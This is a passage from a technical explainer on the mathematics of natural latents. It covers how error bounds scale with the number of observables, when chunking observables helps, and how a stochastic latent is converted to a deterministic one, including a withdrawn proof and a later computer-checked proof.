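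These modellers arguably don't approximately agree at all, since one is nearly certain that X₁ and X₂ are equal and the other is nearly certain that they are not. Even according to the post, 50 bits can change a distribution dramatically. A reader commented that a small amount of evidence should be able to change someone's concepts, as when a short paper settles a dispute between two theories.

With a large alphabet, even distributions that are close can have very different mediation errors. Suppose one modeller is certain that the channel is broken, and another thinks there is one chance in a thousand that it works. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001, and the KL divergence from the first distribution to the second is 0.0014 bits. Yet a constant latent has no mediation error under the first distribution and an error of about 1,000 bits under the second.

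The post suggests constructing the latents instead by redrawing each observable from its distribution given the others. In the original example, the two modellers' latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they contain, but the modellers now agree to within about 100 bits, on average, on what a given value of the latent implies about the observables. A later addition to the post proves a general bound for latents of this kind, but the bound grows with the number of observables.

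## How do the natural-latent theorems scale with the number of observables?

Two modellers agree on the distribution of some observables but explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a latent that mediates between the observables determines any latent that is redundant over them. Let Λ have a mediation error of ε_med, and let Λ′ have a redundancy error of at most ε_red at every observable. Then

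H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Neither the number of observables, n, nor the alphabet size appears in this bound, because each observable on its own nearly determines Λ′. Under leave-one-out redundancy, where it may take n − 1 observables to determine Λ′, the best general bound grows in proportion to n.

### Two observables

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* proves the theorem for two observables and compares Λ to a pipe between X₁ and X₂. If information can pass between them only through the pipe, then any information present at both ends must also be in the pipe.

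The chain rule turns this picture into a proof. What Λ leaves uncertain about Λ′ is what X₁ would add, plus what remains uncertain even then:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁Λ).

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X₁). For the other term, we add X₂ and split the result:

I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′X₂;X₁|Λ) = I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|X₂Λ).

Here the last term is at most H(Λ′|X₂), so

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

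The post's own proof uses diagrams and applies the Dangly Bit Lemma twice. It starts from X₁ ← Λ → X₂, which has an error of ε_med, and attaches one copy of Λ′ to X₁ and another to X₂. Each copy adds at most ε_red to the error. Dropping X₁ and X₂ leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, whose error is H(Λ′|Λ).

The 2 in the bound is necessary for two observables. Suppose two fire alarms are independent and each rings on one day in a thousand, so each alarm's state has an entropy of 0.0114 bits. Let Λ be a constant, which mediates exactly between the alarms, and let Λ′ be the state of both alarms. The conditional entropy of Λ′ is 0.0114 bits given either alarm's state and 0.0228 bits, twice as much, given Λ.

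If both modellers use natural latents, the theorem applies in both directions, so each latent determines the other to within ε_med + 2ε_red. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose the first modeller wants a latent that every possible mediator determines to within ε. X₁ is a mediator between X₁ and X₂, because knowing X₁ leaves no uncertainty about it. So X₁ must determine the latent to within ε, and by symmetry so must X₂. For two observables, redundancy is therefore necessary and sufficient for the guarantee, up to constants.

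### When each observable determines the latent

With more than two observables, the proof still needs only two of them, and any two will do. The bound is therefore the smallest value of

I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ|Λ) + H(Λ′|Xᵢ) + H(Λ′|Xⱼ)

over all pairs. Adding observables can lower this minimum but never raise it. A single observable is not enough, because then there is nothing to mediate. A constant would count as a perfect mediator, and X₁ itself would be a perfectly redundant latent that the constant says nothing about.

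The mediation error over all n observables, ε_med, is usually much larger than the error for the best pair. If we divide the observables into n/2 separate pairs, the information shared within the pairs given Λ adds up to at most the total correlation given Λ, so at least one pair has an error of at most 2ε_med/n. For example, suppose a litre of gas is divided into a million chunks with a total mediation error of 1,000 bits, and each chunk determines the rounded temperature to within 0.001 bits. Some pair of chunks then shares at most 0.002 bits given Λ, and the bound is 0.004 bits.

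Using all the observables at once gives a still better result. For each one, I(Λ′;Xᵢ|Λ) is the information it adds about Λ′. The sum of these can exceed the information that all the observables together add, because several of them may supply the same information, but the excess is at most the total correlation given Λ:

Σᵢ I(Λ′;Xᵢ|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;X|Λ) + total correlation given Λ.

Each term on the left is at least H(Λ′|Λ) − H(Λ′|Xᵢ), and the first term on the right is at most H(Λ′|Λ). Rearranging gives

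H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ (total correlation given Λ + Σᵢ H(Λ′|Xᵢ)) / (n − 1).

For two observables, this bound is the same as the earlier one. For many observables, it is close to ε_med/n + ε_red, so the coefficient of ε_red falls from 2 toward 1 as n grows. In the gas example, the bound is 0.002 bits.

### When it takes all but one

Single-observable redundancy is a demanding condition. One roll of a die, for example, doesn't determine the die's bias. The condition is also stronger than the guarantee requires when n is greater than two. X₁ alone may not mediate in that case, because X₂ and X₃ may share information that X₁ lacks. All the observables except Xᵢ together always mediate, because only Xᵢ can vary once they are fixed. In an earlier version of their paper, from March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell used this fact to show that the guarantee requires leave-one-out redundancy. They also proved that leave-one-out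 redundancy is sufficient in the exact case.

In the approximate case, Wentworth and Lorell noted that their error bound grows with n, and called it "quite poor" for a thousand rolls of a die. *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a post that reproves the theorem without diagrams, shows why the bound grows. Its proof of the earlier version derives one inequality for each observable and adds up all n of them. By contrast, its proof for two blocks of observables takes three lines and uses each assumption once or twice.

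A similar sum gives an explicit bound in terms of the dual total correlation. Let D be the dual total correlation of the observables given Λ, and let D′ be the same quantity given both Λ and Λ′. From the definition,

D − D′ = I(Λ′;X|Λ) − Σᵢ I(Λ′;Xᵢ|X₋ᵢΛ),

where X stands for all the observables and X₋ᵢ for all of them except Xᵢ. Since D′ cannot be negative,

I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≤ D + Σᵢ I(Λ′;Xᵢ|X₋ᵢΛ).

Each term in the sum is the information that Xᵢ adds about Λ′ when the other observables are already known, which is at most H(Λ′|X₋ᵢ). Adding what remains uncertain about Λ′ when everything else is known gives

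H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ D + Σᵢ H(Λ′|X₋ᵢ) + H(Λ′|X).

We can drop the last term because each term of the sum is a difference, H(Λ′|X₋ᵢΛ) − H(Λ′|XΛ), and the subtracted part, which we ignored, is at least as large as the last term. For n = 2, the result is again the two-observable theorem, because each observable is then all but one of the observables and D is I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

If every leave-one-out error is at most ε_red, the sum is at most nε_red. The other term, D, also depends on n when ε_med is the total correlation, as it is for Wentworth and Lorell. The total correlation and the dual total correlation add up to Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;X₋ᵢ|Λ), and each of those n terms is at most ε_med, so D is at most (n − 1)ε_med. The full bound is therefore

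H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ (n − 1)ε_med + nε_red.

Neither coefficient can be any smaller. To see this for the second, suppose a thousand fire alarms are independent and each rings on one day in a thousand. Because the alarms are independent, a constant mediates exactly. Let Λ′ be the complete record of which alarms rang. Given all the alarms but one, only the missing alarm's entry is uncertain, so each leave-one-out error is 0.0114 bits. The whole record has an entropy of 11.4 bits, which is exactly n = 1000 times the leave-one-out error.

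A machine with a thousand displays that runs on one day in a hundred illustrates the first coefficient. When it runs, it shows the results of 999 fair coin tosses and sets the last display so that the number of heads is even. On other days, all the displays are blank. Let Λ be whether the machine ran, and let Λ′ be everything on the displays. Given Λ, the total correlation is one bit when the machine runs and zero otherwise, so it averages 0.01 bits. Any 999 displays determine Λ′ exactly, but Λ leaves 999 bits of Λ′ uncertain when the machine runs, or 9.99 bits on average over all days.

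In this example, both latents are natural in the leave-one-out sense. Λ has a mediation error of 0.01 bits, Λ′ has none because it includes all the observables, and any 999 displays determine both latents. Yet Λ′ contains almost ten bits more than Λ. Under single-observable redundancy, the theorem would limit this difference to a small multiple of the errors, but that condition fails here because a single display reveals very little of Λ′.

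### Majorities and tribes

A complete record of the observables is a poor example of a concept, but the growth also occurs for latents that summarise the observables in a single bit. Suppose the observables are 1,001 fair coin tosses, and Λ′ is 1 if there are more heads than tails and 0 otherwise. The coins are independent, so a constant again mediates exactly. Any 1,000 of the coins determine Λ′ unless they split 500–500, which happens about 2.5% of the time. In that case the last coin decides, and Λ′ has one bit of uncertainty. Each leave-one-out error is therefore about 0.025 bits, but Λ′ has one bit of entropy, which is about 40 times as much.

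For larger n, the ratio grows like the square root of n. With a million and one coins, a tie among the first million has probability 0.0008, and the ratio is about 1,250. The general bound is still much too high in these cases. For 1,001 coins, the leave-one-out errors add up to 25 bits.

Computer scientists and mathematicians have studied this question in terms of the influence of a variable on a yes-or-no function, which is the probability that the other variables leave the function's value undecided. For fair, independent coins, the influence equals the leave-one-out error in bits, because the other coins either settle the value or leave it equally likely to be 0 or 1, depending on the last coin.

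If a function is balanced, meaning equally likely to be 0 or 1, the bound above reduces to 1 ≤ Σᵢ influenceᵢ, so at least one influence must be 1/n or more. According to *Every decision tree has an influential variable*, a 1985 paper by Ben-Or and Linial on collective coin flipping was the first to study how small the largest influence can be. They constructed a balanced function, called "tribes", whose largest influence is of order log(n)/n, and conjectured that no balanced function has a largest influence of smaller order.

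In the tribes function, coins are divided into tribes of equal size, and the value is 1 if at least one tribe is all heads. *Influential coalitions for Boolean Functions* (2014) gives the tribe size that makes the function roughly balanced, about log₂ n − log₂ log₂ n for n coins. With 709 tribes of ten coins (7,090 in all), a given tribe is all heads with probability 1/1,024, and the chance that at least one is all heads is very close to one half. A coin affects the value only if the nine others in its tribe are heads, which has probability 1/512, and no other tribe is all heads, which has probability about one half. The leave-one-out error is therefore about 0.00098 bits, and the latent's entropy is over a thousand times as large.

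The table compares three latents over about the same number of independent observables. In each case a constant mediates exactly, so the error in the conclusion equals the latent's entire entropy.

| Latent | Observables | Leave-one-out error (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of fair coins | 7,091 | 0.0095 | 1 | 106 |
| Tribes of ten fair coins | 7,090 | 0.00098 | 1 | 1,023 |
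| Record of rare alarms | 7,090 | 0.0114 | 81 | 7,090 |

Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved the conjecture, up to a constant factor, in 1988. *On the Analysis of Boolean Functions and Fourier-Entropy-Influence Conjecture* (2023) states the theorem as a lower bound in which some variable of the function f always has an influence of at least c · Var(f) · log(n)/n, where c is a fixed positive constant. The bound has to include the variance because a function that is nearly always 0 can have tiny influences. For example, a function that is 1 only if every coin is heads gives each coin an influence of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ (*Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation*, 2011).

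For balanced one-bit latents over fair, independent coins, the theorem lowers the worst-case ratio from n to a multiple of n/log n, and the tribes function shows that at most the constant can be improved. The logarithm makes little difference here, although *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) remarks that it makes a crucial difference in many applications. The ratio n/log n still grows without limit, so no bound for leave-one-out redundancy with fixed constants is possible, even for one-bit latents.

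Requiring the latent to remain nearly certain after the loss of several observables at once does not help much either. *Influential coalitions for Boolean Functions* describes a balanced function, due to Ajtai and Linial, on which any set of coins has almost no influence if its size grows more slowly than n/log² n. For large n, one can remove any such set, even one with very many coins, and the rest will still almost always determine the value. Yet the coins are independent, so a constant mediates exactly and has no information about the function's value.

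### Fewer, larger observables

These examples suggest removing a fixed fraction of the observables rather than a fixed number. Chunking does this. With m blocks, the leave-one-out bound becomes

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ D + (sum of the m errors when one block is missing),

where D is now the dual total correlation of the blocks given Λ. The coefficient of the largest redundancy error is m, however many observables the blocks contain. With two blocks it is 2, and leave-one-out redundancy is the same as single-observable redundancy.

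Wentworth and Lorell's example of a coin with unknown bias already divides the flips into two blocks of 1,000, so its redundancy error of 0.058 bits gives a bound of only about 0.12 bits.

Now suppose each flip is a separate observable. To avoid ties, we use 2,001 flips, again with every bias equally likely, and let Λ′ be the majority of all of them. Every possible number of heads among 2,000 flips is then equally likely, so the chance of a 1,000–1,000 tie is 1/2,001. After a tie, the left-out flip is equally likely to be heads or tails, so each leave-one-out error is 1/2,001 of a bit. The 2,001 errors add up to exactly one bit, which is also the entropy of Λ′, so we learn nothing from the bound.

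Adding flips does not reduce the sum, which is one bit for any odd number of flips. The chance that a given flip is decisive falls in proportion to 1/n, but there are n flips that might be decisive. With two batches, however, the redundancy error falls as flips are added, from 0.058 bits with a thousand flips per batch to about 0.002 bits with a million.

The next table uses the same 2,001 flips and their majority but varies the number of blocks. The actual uncertainty about the majority given the bias is about 0.029 bits.

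| Blocks | Flips in each | Error with one block missing (bits) | Bound (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 1,000 | 0.029 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 667 | 0.021 | 0.062 |
| 10 | about 200 | 0.0097 | 0.097 |
| 100 | about 20 | 0.0029 | 0.29 |
| 2,001 | 1 | 0.0005 | 1 |

Smaller blocks make each error smaller, but not by enough to offset the larger number of blocks. Going from ten blocks to a hundred, for example, divides each error by a little over three but multiplies the number of errors by ten. *calculating natural latents via resampling*, a post about finding natural latents that aren't known in advance, recommends using two or three blocks to turn leave-one-out redundancy into the stronger kind.

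### Where to cut

The blocks have to be nearly independent given Λ, and whether they are can depend on how we divide the observables. Suppose we survey 500 married couples in a town where opinion is evenly divided, and spouses agree three times out of four. Given the state of opinion in the town, different couples answer independently. The mediation error is zero if each couple stays within one block, but if we put all the husbands in one block and all the wives in the other, each couple contributes 0.19 bits, for a total of 94 bits.

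In a gas, chunks that touch may share information that the temperature doesn't account for. A one-litre cube of air contains a million cubic millimetres, which touch at almost three million faces. A flat cut through the middle divides them into two blocks and crosses only 10,000 of these faces. If the small cubes instead alternated between the two blocks, like the squares of a chessboard, the cut would cross all of the faces.

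We can also discard the observables near the cut, because the two-block theorem in *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* does not require the blocks to include all the observables. This reduces the mediation error if the dependence fades with distance, and it does no harm as long as each block still determines Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell describe the same idea for a Markov chain in which part of the state changes much more slowly than the rest. The only observables are the initial state and the state T steps later. For example, the state could consist of two bits, one that switches with probability 0.1 at each step and one that switches with probability one in a million, with the slow bit's initial value as the latent. After one step, the mediation error is 0.53 bits, because the fast bit still carries that much information about its initial value. After 20 steps, the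 mediation error is 0.0001 bits, and the redundancy error, which comes from the small chance that the slow bit has switched, is 0.0003 bits. After a million steps, the slow bit carries almost no information about its initial value, so the redundancy error is nearly one bit.

So T has to be long enough that the fast bit's final state is nearly independent of its starting state, but short enough that the slow bit's final state is still strongly correlated with its starting state. If we kept all 21 states from the first 20 steps as separate observables, the mediation error would be over ten bits, because the fast bit would add 0.53 bits at each step.

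### Latents that no block determines

Chunking also fails if any block doesn't determine the latent, though a different cut sometimes solves the problem. Suppose two of a company's thousand employees know a password. If either one is absent, the other still knows it, so the leave-one-out error is zero. But if we divide the employees into two blocks and put both of these people in the same block, the other block has no information about the password. A cut that separates them gives a redundancy error of zero for both blocks.

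For the majority of 1,001 fair coins, no split into two blocks gives a useful bound. Half the coins still leave about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the majority, so the two redundancy errors add up to 1.44 bits, which is more than the latent's entropy. For the tribes function, half the coins leave 0.62 bits of uncertainty if each tribe is kept within a block and 0.98 bits if every tribe is split down the middle. Any valid bound must be at least one bit here, because the coins are independent and so a constant mediates between them.

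Flips of a coin with unknown bias have a common cause, the bias, so each half of the flips contains information about the other, unlike with fair coins. Each half gives a good estimate of the bias, which is usually enough to predict the majority in the other half.

Chunking can even turn a bound of zero into a large one. When a thousand coins always show an even number of heads, any 999 of them determine the complete list of results, Λ′. If some latent Λ mediates exactly, the dual total correlation given Λ is zero, so by the leave-one-out theorem Λ determines the whole list. But a block of 500 coins leaves 499 bits of the list uncertain, so with two such blocks the bound rises from zero to 998 bits.

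The precision of the latent matters too. *calculating natural latents via resampling* tests its methods on 24 measurements of an unknown quantity, each with random noise half as large as the typical variation in the quantity. No finite number of noisy measurements can determine a continuous quantity exactly, so the paper measures the redundancy error as the information the other measurements would add about the quantity. The error is 2.14 bits after one measurement and 0.030 bits after 23.

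The same calculation for a block of 12 measurements gives 0.49 bits. Chunking therefore gives a much smaller error than using single measurements, but taking more measurements cannot reduce it further. Doubling the number of measurements narrows the estimate by a factor of about 1.4, or about half a bit, whether we start with a dozen measurements or a million.

Rounding the latent removes this obstacle but discards some information. In the coin example, the second batch predicts the first batch's median poorly only when the bias is close to one half. Suppose we instead record which of ten equal ranges contains the proportion of heads in the first batch. Near each of the nine boundaries between ranges, the second batch may indicate the wrong range. The redundancy error rises from 0.058 to about 0.44 bits, although the latent now contains 3.3 bits instead of one. The uncertain zones around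 the boundaries shrink as the batches grow, so for any fixed set of ranges we can make the error as small as we like by using large enough batches.

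## Can a noisy latent be replaced by a deterministic one at a fixed cost?

No finite number of flips determines the exact bias of a coin, so the bias can't satisfy the redundancy condition used so far, however well it explains the flips. Wentworth and Lorell therefore also work with a weaker condition. A latent Λ over two observables is a stochastic natural latent if these three errors are small:

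I(X₁;X₂|Λ), I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂).

The first is the mediation error, as before. The other two are small if either observable tells us almost everything about Λ that the pair can tell us, even if that isn't much. A deterministic natural latent has to meet the stricter condition, with H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) in place of the last two errors. By the chain rule,

H(Λ|X₁) = I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + H(Λ|X₁X₂),

so the two kinds of redundancy error differ by the uncertainty about Λ that remains when we know both observables.

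A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave this example. Suppose your mirror fogs up and you get goose pimples below a certain temperature. If you know the temperature, you learn nothing more about your skin from the mirror. If you know whether the mirror is fogged, you learn nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know the temperature to within several degrees. The temperature is a stochastic natural latent, and the matching deterministic one is whether the temperature is below the threshold.

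A stochastic latent can also contain any amount of irrelevant noise. Adding an unrelated die roll to a latent leaves all three stochastic errors unchanged, but raises H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) by 2.6 bits each. If two modellers each add their own die roll, neither can work out the other's latent. The theorem that a mediator determines every redundant latent therefore has to assume the deterministic condition.

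Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data than deterministic ones, because it is enough to find three variables where each mediates between the other two. Wentworth and Lorell asked whether a stochastic latent guarantees that a deterministic one exists with errors at most a constant times as large. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof, preferably with a constant of 2 or 3. A factor that grew with the entropy of the system would not be useful, since some deterministic latent always exists if we allow large enough errors.

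### When the errors are zero

The exact version is true. If all three stochastic errors are zero, any values x₁ and x₂ that can occur together give the same distribution for Λ, because conditioning on either one alone gives the same distribution as conditioning on both. If we link every such pair, the values fall into blocks with no links between them, and every value in a block gives the same distribution for Λ.

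Each observable determines the block on its own. The observables are independent given Λ, so Λ must determine the block too. Otherwise, they would still share information about the block after conditioning on Λ. The rest of Λ is noise unrelated to the observables. The observables are therefore independent given the block, and the block is a deterministic natural latent with no error.

This argument fails with even a little noise. If one person in a million uses a bus stop in the wrong town, the links can join all the towns into a single block. The exact proof of the implication with no finite λ, among the four variables A, B, C and D, broke down in the same way, so we can't assume that a constant factor exists here.

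### Resampling the latent

In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof. It starts by resampling the latent, replacing Λ with a new value, Λ*, drawn from the distribution of Λ given X₂. Λ* is therefore independent of X₁ given X₂, so one redundancy error is exactly zero.

Next, the proof takes a latent whose three errors are each no larger than those of Λ*, and none of which can be reduced without increasing another. Suppose two values of this latent can both occur with the same value of X₂. Wentworth and Lorell showed that the two values then imply the same distribution for X₁, so merging them increases none of the errors. After all such mergers, X₂ determines the latent.

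All this is useful only if resampling does not increase the other two errors much. Wentworth and Lorell claimed in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) that if both redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε, the remaining redundancy error of Λ* is at most 9ε.

The argument for 9ε had three steps.

- Dilute the latent by keeping Λ with probability p and otherwise replacing it with a fixed symbol. This multiplies every error by p. A latent that violated the bound would therefore give diluted latents that violate it with errors as small as we like, so it is enough to prove the bound for tiny errors.
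- Replace each KL divergence by a squared distance. A Taylor expansion gives D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P − √Q)² for distributions that are close together, with the divergence in natural units rather than bits.
- Use the triangle inequality. A path of three stages, each of length at most √(ε/2), joins the two distributions whose divergence is the new error. The whole path is at most 3√(ε/2) long, and squaring and doubling that gives 9ε.

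Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake after about twenty hours of working through the proof in the hope of improving the constant. The Taylor expansion requires the ratio P/Q to be close to 1. Dilution shrinks P and Q by the same factor, so their difference becomes small but their ratio does not change. For example, if an event has probability 0.001 under P and 0.00001 under Q, the true divergence is 2.2 times the approximation, regardless of the amount of dilution. If a rare event is a million times less likely under Q than under P, the factor is 6.4, and it grows without limit as the ratio increases.

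### Two alarms

The claim itself is also false. In Gillen and Harwood's first counterexample, the new error was more than 10 times the larger of the two old errors. With Lorell's help, they then found a family of distributions in which this ratio goes to infinity.

A simple example of the effect uses two smoke alarms, X₁ and X₂. Each day there is a small probability q that both ring, q that only X₁ rings, and q that only X₂ rings. Otherwise both are silent. Let Λ be 1 if both ring and 0 if not. Someone who observes only one alarm has one bit of uncertainty about Λ if it rings, and none if it is silent. Each alarm rings with probability 2q, so each redundancy error is 2q bits. The mediation error is only about 1.4q² bits.

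Now resample Λ from X₂. When X₂ rings, Λ* is a fair coin toss, and when X₂ is silent, Λ* is 0. Its remaining redundancy error is

I(Λ*;X₂|X₁) ≈ q · (½ log₂(1/q) + 0.84).

The ratio of this to the original 2q is 2.9 when q is one in a thousand, 5.4 when q is one in a million and 10.4 when q is one in a trillion, and it grows without limit as q shrinks.

The growth comes from days when only X₂ rings and Λ* comes out as 1. To someone who knows only that X₁ is silent, such a day is almost impossible, so learning about X₂ changes the picture by about log₂(1/q) bits. The original latent has no such days, since it is never 1 when an alarm is silent. (The published claim assumed that every combination of values had positive probability. Giving the missing combinations a small enough probability barely changes these figures.)

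The constant fails because KL divergence averages the logarithms of probability ratios, and these logarithms can be arbitrarily large if the probabilities are extreme enough. Neither n nor the alphabet size causes the failure, since there are only two observables here and every variable is binary.

The slow growth also helps explain why nobody noticed earlier. Wentworth and Lorell had searched numerically for bad cases and, based on the results, expected to lower the bound from 9ε to about 4ε. They had found a few examples like Gillen and Harwood's, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, but attributed them to rounding errors. Some of the final counterexamples contain probabilities of around 10⁻⁹⁰, and checking them required arbitrary-precision software.

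### Applying both redundancy conditions in turn

Lorell did salvage a related theorem. Let P be the joint distribution of X₁, X₂ and Λ, and define three altered versions of it, all with the same distribution of the observables:

- Q draws Λ from its distribution given X₁.
- S draws Λ from its distribution given X₂.
- R does both in turn. It starts from X₂, draws a fresh value of X₁ from its distribution given X₂, and then draws Λ given that fresh value.

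The divergences D(P‖Q) and D(P‖S) are the two redundancy errors of Λ. The theorem is that

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

Imposing both conditions, one after the other, introduces a total error of at most the sum of their errors. The constant factor in this bound is 1 for alphabets of any size, and the proof has two steps.

S and R both choose Λ by looking at X₂ alone, so the ratio between them depends only on X₂ and Λ. P and S agree on the joint distribution of those two variables, and therefore

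D(P‖R) = D(P‖S) + D(S‖R).

It remains to show that D(S‖R) is at most D(P‖Q). For a fixed value of X₂, the distribution of Λ under S is an average of P(Λ|x₁,x₂) over x₁, and under R it is an average of P(Λ|x₁) with the same weights. Averaging two families of distributions with the same weights never increases the KL divergence between them.

For the alarms, the right side of the theorem is 4q bits and the left side is about 3.1q bits, however small q is. The theorem measures error from the original P, which gives probability zero to days when Λ is 1 and an alarm is silent, so the huge probability ratios on those days do not affect the error. The failed claim measured error from the resampled distribution, which gives those days probability q/2, so the theorem could not simply replace the failed step.

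The inequality also does not extend to all diagrams. Lorell conjectured that it held for arbitrary Bayes nets, then found counterexamples numerically. The version with one redundancy diagram and the mediation diagram held in the tests.

Another approach was to change the measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average and takes the mean of the two KL divergences. A probability under either distribution is at most twice the probability under the average, so the log ratios never exceed one bit. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence also obeys the triangle inequality, which the failed proof had needed. In October 2025 Lorell proved that, with errors measured this way, resampling conserves both redundancy and mediation. If the original errors are all ε, the new ones are at most 9ε, the same factor as in the withdrawn claim. But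 the theorem does not bound errors in the entropies that define a deterministic latent.

### Copying an observable or ignoring both

Two deterministic latents are always available. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X₁;X₂). A copy of X₁ has no mediation error, and its only redundancy error is H(X₁|X₂). We can equally well copy X₂. Harwood noted that the best of the three has a total error of

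min[ I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂), H(X₂|X₁) ].

Copying works well if the observables are nearly the same, and the constant works well if they are nearly independent. In between, noise can help. For two fair coins that agree 89% of the time, the constant and the copies each have a total error of half a bit, and no other function of the coins does better. A noisy latent can reduce the total to 0.275 bits. When the coins agree, this latent takes their common value 95% of the time and the opposite value otherwise. When they disagree, it is a fair coin toss. Its mediation error is 0.070 bits and each redundancy error is 0.1025 bits.

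The deterministic total is 1.82 times the stochastic one. This is also the largest ratio that Harwood and Gillen found for any pair of binary observables in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). For observables with three values each, their optimiser often got stuck on suboptimal latents, and the largest credible ratios were around 1.79. They took these results as moderately strong evidence that the ratio has a constant upper bound.

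They hoped to prove it by showing that the total error of a stochastic latent is always at least some fixed fraction of the minimum above. A reader's counterexample shows that this bound does not hold. Suppose two strings of 2k random bits share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are a natural latent with no error, but the mutual information and both conditional entropies are k bits. Even with binary observables, the minimum can be much larger than the error of another latent. If the smoke alarms both ring on one day in a million, a constant latent has an error of 17 millionths of a bit and a copy has a larger one, while a latent that records whether both rang has an error of four millionths.

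### A computer-checked proof

Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of experiments with language models that wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem states that there is a universal constant C with the following property. For any two observables with finitely many values, some function Γ of the observables satisfies

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C · [ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ]

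for every latent Λ. The alphabets can be as large as we like, and the probabilities as extreme.

Lorell's proof gave C = 1771, but Lorell did not explain the proof in prose or say where the number comes from. Within weeks, other people lowered C to 698, then 517, then 96. The proof with C = 698 uses maximal correlation, the largest correlation that any function of X₁ can have with any function of X₂. Alexis Olson combined several people's work into a single Lean proof and got C below 7.

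For binary observables, a factor of 2 is always enough, which Olson also proved in Lean. But a computer-assisted proof about one explicit distribution shows that observables with more values can need a factor above 2. The best constant is therefore between 2 and 7.

This restores the guarantee for modellers with noisy latents. If Λ has a total stochastic error of ε, then by the theorem there is a Γ with a total error of at most 7ε. A mediator determines a redundant latent to within the sum of their errors, so Λ determines Γ to within ε + 7ε = 8ε.

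A second modeller whose different stochastic latent also has a total error of ε can work out the same Γ to within 8ε. Both modellers have noisy versions of the same deterministic latent, though the noise may differ.

### Why the errors have to be added up

The theorem bounds the sum of the errors, so Γ may have a larger mediation error than Λ. One of the people improving the constant wanted instead a Γ that mediates at least as well as Λ and has redundancy errors at most a constant times as large. Anthropic's model Claude found a counterexample to that version, again using two coins.

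Suppose the coins agree 89% of the time and so share 0.5 bits. Let Λ be a copy of X₁ with probability 1% and blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 0.495 bits, and its redundancy errors total 0.005 bits. A constant function of the coins has a mediation error of 0.5 bits, which is slightly too high. Every other function has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.5 bits, which is at least 100 times Λ's total. If Λ is a copy with probability 0.1% instead, the ratio is at least 1,000. The ratio grows without limit as that probability shrinks, so no fixed factor works.

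Letting the mediation error rise by only 0.005 bits avoids the problem, since the constant latent then qualifies and has no redundancy error. The problem arises because a stochastic latent can achieve any compromise between the errors of two deterministic ones by switching between them at random, whereas a deterministic latent must be one of the two.

### More than two observables

Lorell's theorem covers two observables. A later proof in Lean covers any number n of observables, for redundancy conditions ranging from single-observable to leave-one-out, but its bound depends on n.

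For single-observable redundancy we can avoid that dependence by applying the two-observable theorem to a well-chosen pair. Let εᵢ = I(Λ;X₋ᵢ|Xᵢ) be what the other observables add about Λ when we know Xᵢ, and let S be the sum of all the εᵢ and the mediation error. If we divide the observables into pairs, the errors within the pairs add up to at most S. So for some pair, which we can call X₁ and X₂,

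e = I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + ε₁ + ε₂ ≤ 3S/n.

The theorem gives a function Γ of this pair with a total error of at most Ce, and Λ determines Γ to within (C + 1)e. For any other observable,

H(Γ|Xᵢ) ≤ I(Γ;Λ|Xᵢ) + H(Γ|Λ) ≤ εᵢ + (C + 1)e.

For mediation, we need to know how much the total correlation can rise when we condition on Γ instead of Λ. The rise is at most

H(Γ|Λ) + Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Λ|Γ).

Each term of the sum is at most (C + 2)e. This holds for X₁ because X₁ shares at most Ce bits with X₂ given Γ, and Λ adds at most ε₂ to the information X₂ gives about X₁. Any other observable adds at most ε₁ to the information X₁ gives about Λ.

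Each of these two calculations has about n terms of size e, but e is at most 3S/n, so n cancels. In total, the deterministic errors are at most (6C + 10)S. With C = 7, this bound is 52 times the sum of the stochastic errors, regardless of the number of observables.

The argument relies on a pair of observables that each contain nearly all the information the rest provide about Λ. Under leave-one-out redundancy there may be no such pair. For example, in 1000 rolls of a die, two rolls provide far less information about its bias than the other 998.

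## Can average errors stay small when there are very many variables?

If each of n variables shares at most ε bits with the rest, their total correlation can still reach (n − 1)ε. This is the joint error for all the variables together. Many questions concern only two or three variables at a time, and the error for a typical pair can be tiny even when the joint error is large.

In the town where spouses agree three times out of four, the answers of 500 married couples have a total correlation of 94 bits given the state of opinion. But two people picked at random from the thousand are married to each other with probability 1/999, so on average two answers share 0.0002 bits. Surveying more couples raises the total and lowers the average.

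A small average error over pairs is enough for latents that can be determined from single observables. Wentworth and Lorell's bound for two observables holds for every pair, so it also holds on average. Therefore, if a latent makes typical pairs of observables nearly independent, it nearly determines any other latent that typical observables each nearly determine, however large the total correlation is.

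### Pinning a few variables

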